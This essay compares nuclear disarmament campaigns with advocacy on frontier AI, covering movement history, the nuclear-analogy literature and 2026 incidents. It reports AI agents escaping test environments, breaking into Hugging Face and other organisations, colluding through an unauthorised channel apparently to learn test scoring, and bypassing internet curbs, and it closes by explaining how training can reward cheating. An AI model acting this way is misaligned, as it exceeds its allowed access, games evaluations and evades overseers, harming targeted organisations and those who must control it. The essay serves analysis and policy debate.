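# How nuclear weapons and frontier AI differ, and what the differences mean for advocacy

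## How campaigns against nuclear weapons worked, and why AI advocates study them

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped one on Hiroshima and one on Nagasaki in August 1945. *How to Save the World*, Meyer's study of citizen campaigns about nuclear weapons, puts the current total at about 12,000, spread across at least nine countries. Frontier AI is much newer. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build.

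People who want governments to slow or control frontier AI often look to the campaigns against nuclear weapons for a model. Officials and AI executives also compare AI with nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), recalled that the comparison took hold quickly after the release of ChatGPT. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the US regulator of nuclear plants. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself with the physicist Leo Szilard, according to a Foreign Affairs article that appeared in Russian as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*.

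People draw the nuclear analogy when they use nuclear weapons, their history or their control as a guide to AI. A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that stops a lesson from one applying to the other. To tell which lessons apply to AI, readers need to know something about what the campaigns against nuclear weapons did and why they sometimes worked.

### Three waves of campaigning

The first wave began within months of Hiroshima. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had understood the danger before almost anyone else and set out to tell the public. The chemist Harold Urey published an appeal for public engagement in November 1945. Albert Einstein told an interviewer in 1946: "To the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy." The Federation of American Scientists (2026), one of the groups this effort produced, took its present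 name in 1946. The scientists campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, while reporting from Japan showed readers what the bombs had done to people. Some in government went further and proposed that nations hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The United States put one version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In Meyer's account, the wave lasted only a few years, until people in the West feared the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

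The second wave formed in the 1950s, when the nuclear powers were testing hydrogen bombs in the open air and radioactive fallout drifted far from the test sites. Activists split the work. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) used lobbying and other conventional politics, while the Committee for Non-violent Action took direct action. One protester, Albert Bigelow, tried to sail into a testing zone. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed underground tests.

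The third wave came in the early 1980s. Arms control talks had stalled, and Ronald Reagan's administration took office planning to enlarge the arsenal and talked of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. American activists responded with the freeze campaign, which called for a mutual, verifiable halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters in many states and cities endorsed the freeze in non-binding ballots, and about a million people rallied for it in New York's Central Park in June 1982. In Europe, millions marched against a new generation of intermediate-range missiles. Cortright (2024) recalls in *Peace Movements and Policy* that the marchers carried placards opposing both the American Cruise and Pershing missiles and the Soviet SS-20. NATO deployed its missiles anyway in 1983. Four years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that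 eliminated that entire class of missiles.

### Seven conditions that turned fear into restraint

Meyer looks to politics to explain when these waves rose and fell. The danger itself does not explain the timing, since the weapons were just as deadly in the quiet years. In his account, movements grow when experts and officials disagree openly and the losing side, seeing no way to win inside government, turns to the public for help. A new weapon, a newly recognised danger such as fallout, or a breakdown in negotiations can set this off. Movements shrink when the government reopens talks or softens its language, because protest then seems less urgent even though the weapons remain. Winning some of its demands therefore makes it harder for a movement to mobilise people for the rest.

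A chain of seven conditions helped campaigners use those openings to turn public fear into limits on weapons. A campaign's target here means the person or body whose decision it tries to change, and its demand means the specific action it asks the target to take.

1. People could picture the harm. Two cities had already suffered it, and fallout later brought a smaller version to people who lived nowhere near a battlefield.
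2. The warnings came from credible messengers: physicists who had built the bomb and, in the 1980s, the US Catholic bishops.
3. A government was able to decide. States built and owned the weapons. Meyer points out that American city and state officials have no access to the levers of nuclear policy and that even members of Congress mostly have indirect influence, so campaigners knew that their target was the president and the officials around him.
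4. Commercial opposition was weak. Arms makers lobbied hard for their contracts, but the government was the only customer, and ordinary firms and consumers lost nothing when it cancelled a missile.
5. The demand was simple. Movements build, as Meyer puts it, around demands that would fit on a placard.
6. Governments could count the things at issue. A missile or a test explosion is a large physical fact, so negotiators could write a number into a treaty and check it afterwards.
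7. The weapons spread slowly. Nobody can make one without enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states would have the bomb within a decade. More than sixty years later the number is nine, and a bargain among a few governments could cover most of the danger.

The sections below cover these conditions in roughly this order. No wave of campaigning had all of them in full strength, and the first few conditions were clearly not enough on their own. The atomic scientists of 1945–46 had the freshest horror to point to and were the best-informed messengers of any wave. They still failed to win international control, because the decision lay with two governments that did not trust each other.

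### What the movements achieved

It is hard to establish how much of the restraint the movements caused. Political leaders seldom credit protesters, especially on national security, so Meyer finds memoirs and interviews with officials of little use. Causation also runs both ways, because a build-up provokes protest that may then restrain it. Some effects appear years after the protests end. Meyer therefore relies on inference, looking for changes in doctrine, weapons programmes, spending and diplomacy that are difficult to explain without the protests.

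On that basis, Meyer credits the movements with real but limited influence: constraints on testing and on some weapons systems, pressure on spending, and support for arms control agreements. An international movement against testing preceded the 1963 test ban treaty, and a campaign against antiballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down other missiles, preceded a treaty limiting them. But the timing is weak evidence that the campaigns caused the treaties. Meyer also notes that the number of nuclear tests went up after 1963. The tests had moved underground, where fewer people worried about them, and he argues that the arms control process helped shield the arms race from further protest.

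In a short article for the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, Cortright makes the stronger claim that progress in limiting nuclear arms has usually come from protest and organised advocacy. He took part in many of the campaigns he describes, so his account calls for some caution, but his best cases are specific. One is the campaign against the MX, a missile that could carry ten warheads. The original plan was to put 200 of them on a mobile basing system across 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, Native American communities, environmentalists, taxpayer groups and the Mormon church opposed the basing plan, and it collapsed. Lobbyists in Washington then worked with activists in the home districts of key legislators to cut the missile's funding, and in 1985 Congress settled on 50 missiles.

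The same fight shows how public pressure could affect policy indirectly. After the administration lost a vote on the missile in late 1982, several members of Congress said they would support it only if the administration negotiated more seriously with Moscow. Disarmament groups disliked the trade, but by late 1983 the White House had accepted congressional proposals for a more flexible position in the talks. Protesters had not asked for this change, but it is easier to trace to their protests than most of the outcomes they did ask for.

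Scholars disagree most about Reagan. Cortright, citing the historian Lawrence Wittner, attributes the administration's turn towards moderation to the freeze movement. The dates support him. Reagan declared in his 1984 State of the Union address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and Gorbachev cannot have caused this change of tone because he came to power in 1985. But Cortright quotes another historian, Henry Maar, as saying that Reagan's landslide re-election did "irreparable damage" to the Freeze Campaign, the organisation at the movement's centre. Cortright replies that the wider movement went on to win votes in Congress, including one in 1992 to cut off funding for nuclear tests, but he concedes that arms negotiations stayed largely deadlocked until Gorbachev arrived.

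The timing supports giving the movement some credit for Reagan's language and his return to diplomacy, but the cuts in weapons needed a Soviet leader who was willing to make them. Meyer suggests the movement may also have helped indirectly, because the revival of arms control gave Gorbachev room to pursue his reforms at home. This is plausible but very hard to test.

Protest explains least about the slow spread of nuclear weapons, the last of the seven conditions. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states forswear nuclear weapons, became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping others out. The Foreign Affairs article, in Minval Politika's translation, also gives reasons other than protest for individual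 countries' decisions. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees, access to markets and the threat of losing military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and got it. AI advocates can learn more about how public pressure limits a weapon from the test ban or the MX than from the history of non-proliferation, which is mostly about what powerful states do to weaker ones.

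### What frontier AI is and what its critics fear

A frontier AI model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, code and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its output, so developers don't write rules for each task. The same model can then write software, summarise a contract or explain a medical result. Companies also run these models as agents, which carry out long series of steps on a computer with little human help. Training a frontier model takes supercomputers and a great deal of money, so few companies build them. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which compete with Chinese developers.

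Some researchers include danger in their definition of frontier AI. Hatz, for example, uses the term for highly capable models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, Gibbons writes that ill-intentioned people might use a released model to develop biological weapons, attack the computer systems behind essential infrastructure, manipulate markets or spread falsehoods. She also worries about the heads of a few companies making decisions that could eventually harm millions. She thinks the nuclear comparison helps here, because the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons has long raised the same objection.

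A separate worry is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* recounts that in 2023 hundreds of leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The fear rested mainly on argument then, but by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported that advanced models had got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Foreign Affairs article treats these incidents as ambiguous because they alarmed Washington but did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives.

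Other critics of AI think extinction is the wrong focus. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), an analysis for the London institute Chatham House, pointed to harms that researchers had already documented, especially to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups.

### What a comparison can and cannot do

People have compared AI to fire, electricity, the human brain and contact with aliens. Such comparisons can make a new thing easier to imagine, suggest what may happen next, or provide a policy to copy. Most of the argument over the nuclear analogy is about copying policies, and Hatz's review is the fullest attempt to find out what else researchers use it for.

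She searched two large academic databases, a preprint archive and the open web for works in English that combined artificial intelligence with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" or "IAEA", and then followed up the reference lists of the works she chose. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and had to draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that engaged too thinly with any nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that proposed to stretch existing treaties over particular military uses of AI. That left 43. She sorted them into four groups:

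- the early history of the technology and the first attempts to govern it
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Public campaigning is not among the four. The closest material is about scientists who gave early warnings, such as Szilard, who tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. The literature is mostly about what governments might learn from the nuclear age, so anyone looking for lessons in advocacy has to combine it with the work of scholars who study social movements, such as Meyer.

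These works and their critics tend to cite the same differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Software is intangible and hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states led the development of nuclear weapons from the start. AI advances quickly and unpredictably, and it is difficult to check what a developer is doing. There is also far less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

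Hatz accepts all of this but still thinks the comparison is worth making, because its main uses do not depend on close similarity. One use is to borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues took the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would perish, and proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage its computing centres. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth uses concepts from nuclear strategy to show how the AI race differs from the Cold War. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating but cannot trust each other to do it. If they play repeatedly, they can settle into a stable pattern, and Kluth sees Cold War deterrence as an example. He doubts that the AI race is stable enough for that, and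 thinks it is more like the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and an accident or a misjudgement can kill both.

History can also show what fails. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, warns AI developers against counting on secrecy to give them time and delaying safety research until just before they reach powerful systems. Hatz considers the finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI valuable in itself. She adds that bold proposals, such as an international monopoly over the largest computing resources, are easier to discuss seriously because serious people in the 1940s proposed international ownership of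 dangerous nuclear activities.

Her evidence is limited because she selected works whose authors had already decided that the nuclear case held lessons for AI, so they were likely to find some. Several of the sharpest critics wrote short pieces for magazines and policy outlets, and she presents these in her chapter as objections to answer. She also notes that two of the reviewed authors, Zaidi and Dafoe, urge caution about their own work because the nuclear age happened once and nobody can draw firm rules from a single case.

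Afina and Lewis are among those critics. They argue that IAEA-style safeguards would fail for AI. A bomb requires special materials with measurable signatures, so inspectors can find tiny traces of them, while AI is software that spreads easily, especially when developers publish it. They prefer models such as the US Food and Drug Administration's staged approval of new products. Writing in June 2023, they also objected that the parallel with nuclear war distorts the debate, since there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI and talk of one drew attention away from present harms. Companies have since reported escapes from test environments, which make loss of control harder to dismiss as purely hypothetical, although they are far from evidence of a threat to human survival. The technical objection has held up better. Horowitz and Kahn make a version of it in AI Frontiers'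 *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, where they call it conceptually flawed to base policy for a general-purpose technology on the nuclear case.

The Foreign Affairs article, as rendered by Minval Politika, also argues that the analogy makes the nuclear record look better than it is. It recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Admirers of the record point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that 81 years have passed without a nuclear war. On this view, advocates who cite nuclear governance as a success are crediting its design for results that came from luck.

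Hatz and the critics disagree less than it first seems. She does not defend copying the IAEA, and most of them do not deny that the history is instructive. LaRoche and Panda, two nuclear policy specialists, discuss both sides in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) and conclude that governing AI at home is the more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons. The effect of the comparison outside universities remains in dispute, and a review of scholarly works cannot settle it. Gibbons gives examples of people taking nuclear history as a reason to build advanced AI first, which should worry anyone who hopes the bomb will serve as an argument for restraint. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project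 2".

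## Warning of a catastrophe that has not happened

After August 1945, campaigners against nuclear weapons did not have to persuade anyone that the danger was real, because people knew that an atomic bomb worked and what a single one did to a city. Survivors could describe it. Nobody doubted the cause, because the US government had announced what it had dropped and where. Anyone who warned of nuclear war was warning that cities would be destroyed this way again, on a larger scale.

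People who warn of losing control of an AI system have no event like the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to point to. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list this as one way nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Governments tried to control the bomb after the world had seen it destroy cities, but they may have to decide about a future technology before seeing anything as shocking.

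The closest nuclear parallel to today's AI advocates is the handful of scientists who gave warnings before Hiroshima. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He told both that an arms race would follow the war and that they should inform the Soviet Union of the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt. By Zaidi and Dafoe's account, Roosevelt mostly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk, and Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

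The early warnings were fairly accurate. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, five years later. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project, usually said it would take twenty years, and President Truman believed him. Wartime secrecy kept Bohr and the others from appealing to the public, whereas AI researchers can publish and campaign, so the failure of the early warnings does not prove that a warning can succeed only after a disaster.

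### What the shock of 1945 made possible, and for how long

Within months of Hiroshima, ideas that had brought Bohr under suspicion had become official American policy. In November 1945 Bush proposed that a United Nations agency first spread scientific information, that inspections follow, and that the United States finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department adapted his plan, and in December Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy.

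The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted, assumed that inspection alone would fail. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's fissionable raw materials and run every plant with a military use. The authority would spread those plants among several countries, so that no country would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Nobody at the time was seriously proposing anything similar for any other weapon.

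Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American plan, told the UN commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Williams (2005), who quotes the speech in a Carnegie Endowment analysis, calls the plan revolutionary. But Baruch had made it harder for Moscow to accept by removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatening violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. His version also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. Each government wanted the other to go first. When the plan came to a vote in December 1946, ten countries supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland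 abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Fear of the bomb was only one reason such plans were taken seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to a world war that had convinced many people ordinary politics had failed, governments that were already building new international bodies, and scientists who used their sudden fame. A future AI disaster might produce similar fear without these other conditions.

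The opening lasted less than a year. In February and March 1946, the press reported on a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By mid-1946, American officials were continuing the talks only for their propaganda value. The Soviets also wanted propaganda from them, as well as information about the American programme.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks on international control of nuclear weapons "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. Powerful Americans who supported control were often lukewarm because they expected the American nuclear monopoly to last. Some backed the talks because control was popular and they could blame the Soviet Union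 if the talks failed. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had led the two governments to discuss a radical plan, but it had not made them trust each other.

### How far Hiroshima explains the movement

American opinion in August 1945 suggests that the sight of a destroyed city is not enough to create a movement. In a Gallup poll taken between 10 and 15 August, 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10% did not. Later that month, 69% told Gallup that the development of the bomb was a good thing, and 17% said it was bad. Most Americans associated the bomb with the end of a terrible war. Opinion turned slowly. By 1998, 61% thought the bomb's development had been a bad thing, but in 2005, 57% still approved of its use in 1945.

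Public views on control were just as hard to interpret. In surveys that Zaidi and Dafoe collected, about 70% of Americans in September 1945 did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October, only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council, while 67% wanted the leading powers to agree never to use atomic bombs as weapons. Everyone had heard of Hiroshima, but people drew different conclusions from it, and the scientists had to argue for theirs.

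They were also arguing against officials' reluctance to speak openly. At a public hearing in autumn 1945, Groves shocked his audience by saying that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. A later report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, raised the concern that it could be dangerous to impress the horrors of such a war on the public in democracies.

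The larger mobilisation came nine years after Hiroshima. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and one died that September. In Japan, more than 30 million people signed a petition against hydrogen bombs.

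The fallout did far less harm than the attacks of 1945, but it gave campaigners some advantages that Hiroshima had not. It hurt people in peacetime, so nobody could say that it had ended a war. Every new open-air test renewed the fear, and governments could remove the cause without giving up a single weapon. *Seismic Impact* (Reed, 2024), a draft paper on nuclear campaigns, credits public fear of fallout with contributing to the test ban of 1963. That fear was not the only cause, since the treaty also came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

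The nuclear freeze movement grew even though no atomic bomb had gone off over a city since 1945. Meyer's examples of what can set off a movement are mostly plans, forecasts and political failures, including government drills for evacuating cities, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter", and the failure of SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty to limit long-range weapons. AI advocates can take some encouragement from this, since it shows that a movement can revive without a new disaster. But supporters of the freeze already knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, so the freeze is weaker evidence that a movement can grow without any past disaster.

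Hiroshima also sped up the arms race that the scientists feared. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the use of the bomb led the Soviet Union to accelerate its programme and Britain to restart its own. The US government published a semi-technical history of the Manhattan Project within a week of Hiroshima, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 translated copies. When the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, the United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb. The total number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

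### The AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

A warning shot is an incident that shows a danger is real but causes far less harm than the feared catastrophe. The fallout of 1954 was a warning shot for nuclear weapons. The best candidates for AI came in the summer of 2026, when companies admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Its systems were attacked between 11 and 13 July, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000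 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Some of the tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), the historian Timothy Garton Ash adds Meta to the list of companies whose agents had got out, and compares the agents to those of a ruthless foreign power. Some of his evidence is weak, since he asked ChatGPT to confirm what OpenAI's agents had called themselves. METR's investigation is a better guide to what those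 agents did.

These incidents confirmed the prediction that AI agents could break into real systems their operators never meant them to touch. But they did not show the public the scale of the larger danger, because there was no ruined city and there were no survivors' accounts. News readers could also reasonably conclude that the companies had run their tests carelessly and needed better procedures.

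### What changed after the incidents and what did not

The companies acted first. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended some riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

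In late September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026) linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). The Press Trust of India (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own report, attributed it to a separate incident on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Days later, Reuters (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

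Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it. The US also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

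By early October 2026, the incidents had changed what companies did for weeks at a time and had given investigators and diplomats a reason to act, but they had not produced a binding limit on training. The companies had chosen their own pauses and could end them. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September, between its two pauses. At the end of that month, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and the accord he signed with six companies was voluntary.

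Opinion polls can show how much the incidents mattered to the public only if pollsters ask precise questions. In the surveys of 1945, support for control varied widely depending on who would do the controlling. A rise in general worry about AI could equally be about jobs or fake videos, and it would not show that people wanted anyone to stop training new models.

### The dispute over whether a disaster is necessary

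Some policy researchers think that serious international rules for AI will have to wait for a disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that politics blocks agreement even where people foresee the risks. The United States and China each want an advantage, smaller powers fear losing access to the technology, and international bodies cannot enforce anything. The paper says rapid progress "may only" become possible when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. It adds that such a crisis would be unwelcome and that crises guarantee neither progress nor good rules.

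They compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the COVID-19 pandemic and WannaCry, malicious software that locked up more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers alike, the public accepts the relevant experts and a suitable institution already exists. The table applies some of these conditions to the nuclear and AI cases, including Hiroshima and the AI agents described above.

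| Event | Was the cause clear? | Who was hurt? | Who was ready to respond? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Yes | Japan alone | A United Nations founded that year | Talks on control, which failed by the end of 1946 |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Yes | All major economies | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | New international rules for banks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Only later, when officials linked it to North Korea | Organisations in many countries, at random | A new British cyber centre, but no international body | Reforms in Britain, little internationally |
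| COVID-19, from 2019 | Disputed | Every country, though governments blamed one another | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers | An agreement with weak or missing commitments |
| AI agents, 2026 | The companies identified their agents, but people could still blame the test set-up | A few organisations | Mainly the companies themselves | Company pauses, inquiries and a US-China channel |

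Official counts of COVID-19 deaths exceed 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Harm on that scale did not produce a strong international system, so the size of a disaster does not by itself determine whether countries build one.

Three cases cannot show that a crisis is necessary, though, and one of the paper's examples suggests that it isn't. Negotiators had drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, years before they could pass it. It passed in 2016 after governments' positions had converged, and the paper mentions no disaster that caused this.

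Garton Ash thinks the Chatham House paper is too optimistic. He puts the chance of some AI disaster at over 90%, but he fears that even an "AI Hiroshima" would not bring humanity together. Companies are competing for profit, and the United States and China are competing for power, and a disaster would not remove either motive. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a few states controlled.

The events of 1946 support his argument more than he claims. The bombing of Hiroshima did not unite the great powers either, even though neither government had to deal with private companies racing to build bombs. The test ban supports Chatham House's argument, because governments did eventually respond to a visible harm. But the treaty came nine years after the fallout of 1954, and it was narrow enough that they went on testing underground. Nuclear history therefore offers little support for expecting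 an AI disaster to produce a comprehensive agreement.

Sceptics about catastrophic risk instead take the absence of a disaster as a sign that the danger is probably small. Afina and Lewis relied on a version of this argument in 2023 when they complained about the lack of hard scientific evidence. Years without a disaster are some evidence of lower risk. Suppose someone in 2022 thought it 50% likely that frontier AI carried a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe every year. Four years without a catastrophe should lower that person's confidence to about 40%.

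But most warnings are about AI systems more capable than the ones in use. Both the people who give these warnings and the sceptics expect no catastrophe for now, so its absence so far cannot show who is right. The columnist Russell Baker saw a similar problem with nuclear strategy in 1982, in a column that Meyer quotes. Baker argued that economists lose the public's trust when their theories put people out of work, but that if the nuclear strategists were wrong, there would be little point in revising anyone's opinion of them.

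Sceptics can fairly reply that a prediction is hard to test if years without a catastrophe never count against it. Advocates can meet this objection by saying in advance what they expect to see at each stage. For example, they could have predicted that agents would break out of their test environments, which has now happened. The incidents of 2026 do not show whether agents would also resist a determined attempt to stop them.

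### How a warning shot can fail

People may blame an AI incident on the wrong cause. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably behind it, and until then an outsider could easily have blamed human criminals. A worse incident might leave governments guessing for much longer, and each could suspect a rival. Wilkinson and colleagues think the dispute over the pandemic's origins kept governments from agreeing that they shared a problem, because they were busy blaming one another.

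Even when everyone knows which system was involved, people can disagree about who or what was at fault. When Garton Ash asked Anthropic's model Claude whether OpenAI's agents had been wrong to attack Hugging Face, the answer was yes, with a caution against blaming the agents. This view is defensible, but it lets a listener conclude that the remedy is better supervision of tests, whereas advocates want people to ask whether anyone should be building such agents yet.

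Incidents can also come to seem routine as disclosures accumulate. By early September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, as Reuters noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company that investigates, apologises and pauses also appears to have the problem under control. In Meyer's account, nuclear protest faded similarly when governments reopened talks. A responsible reaction by an AI company could therefore reduce the pressure for outside rules, even if the company acts in good faith.

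After Hiroshima, other governments saw what the weapon could do and hurried to get it. This is the most dangerous way for a warning to fail. An AI agent that breaks into a well-defended system frightens the people responsible for security, but it also shows military planners a capability they might want. The risk is greatest when one country suffers most of the harm, because its rivals can then treat the incident as a weakness to exploit. An AI failure that hit the American and Chinese banking systems on the same day would probably be a better basis for an agreement than a far more destructive attack on one of them.

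### Preparing for a warning shot

The scientists of 1946 often reacted too late. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the spy scandal and Baruch's appointment both caught them unprepared, and that they never found an effective response to either. A fight over a domestic atomic energy law also took time they could have spent examining the international plans. Secretary of State James Byrnes made a different mistake in late 1945. He left powerful sceptics in Congress out of his early diplomacy, and they undermined it.

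Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare most of their response before a crisis begins. They recommend draft treaties that settle the main obligations but leave other parts for negotiators to adapt to the particular crisis. The drafts would include agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Government AI safety institutes would get formal emergency powers, with the conditions for using them written down beforehand and subject to democratic oversight. Governments would also need technical means to shut a model down, private lines of communication with rivals, and arrangements for getting information from AI companies, which hold most of it.

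Campaigners can do the same on a smaller scale. They can decide which incidents they would treat as serious, find experts whom the public already trusts on hacking or banking, and agree on a request that an official could grant within weeks. They also need to be careful with the facts in the first few days. An advocate who announces AI's Hiroshima when the cause was an ordinary software fault will find it harder to get a hearing next time.

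Drafting a treaty in advance risks leaving some countries out. After the financial crisis, richer economies wrote most of the new rules and poorer countries had little say. If the United States and its allies draft an AI treaty alone and present it just after a disaster, China may well distrust it, as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan. Chinese officials and scientists would therefore need to take part in the drafting before any disaster occurs.

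## Explaining danger from a system that may act on its own goals

A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone uses it. Campaigners therefore had to explain what an explosion would do and why the people in charge might set one off. Most listeners already understood the second part, because people know that governments fight wars and officials make mistakes. People who warn of losing control of AI have more to explain. They have to say why a machine that a company built to be useful would do something the company did not want, and why the company would not simply turn it off.

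### The steps of the argument

The argument starts with training, in which developers reward a frontier model for output that scores well with human raters or automatic tests. The model ends up with whatever tendencies earned good scores, not with a goal that developers wrote into it. A model that earns points for passing tests may learn to do the work properly or to get a pass by any means. Developers can find it hard to tell which it has learned, because both earn the points. The difference shows later, when cheating becomes easy or an honest solution is impossible.

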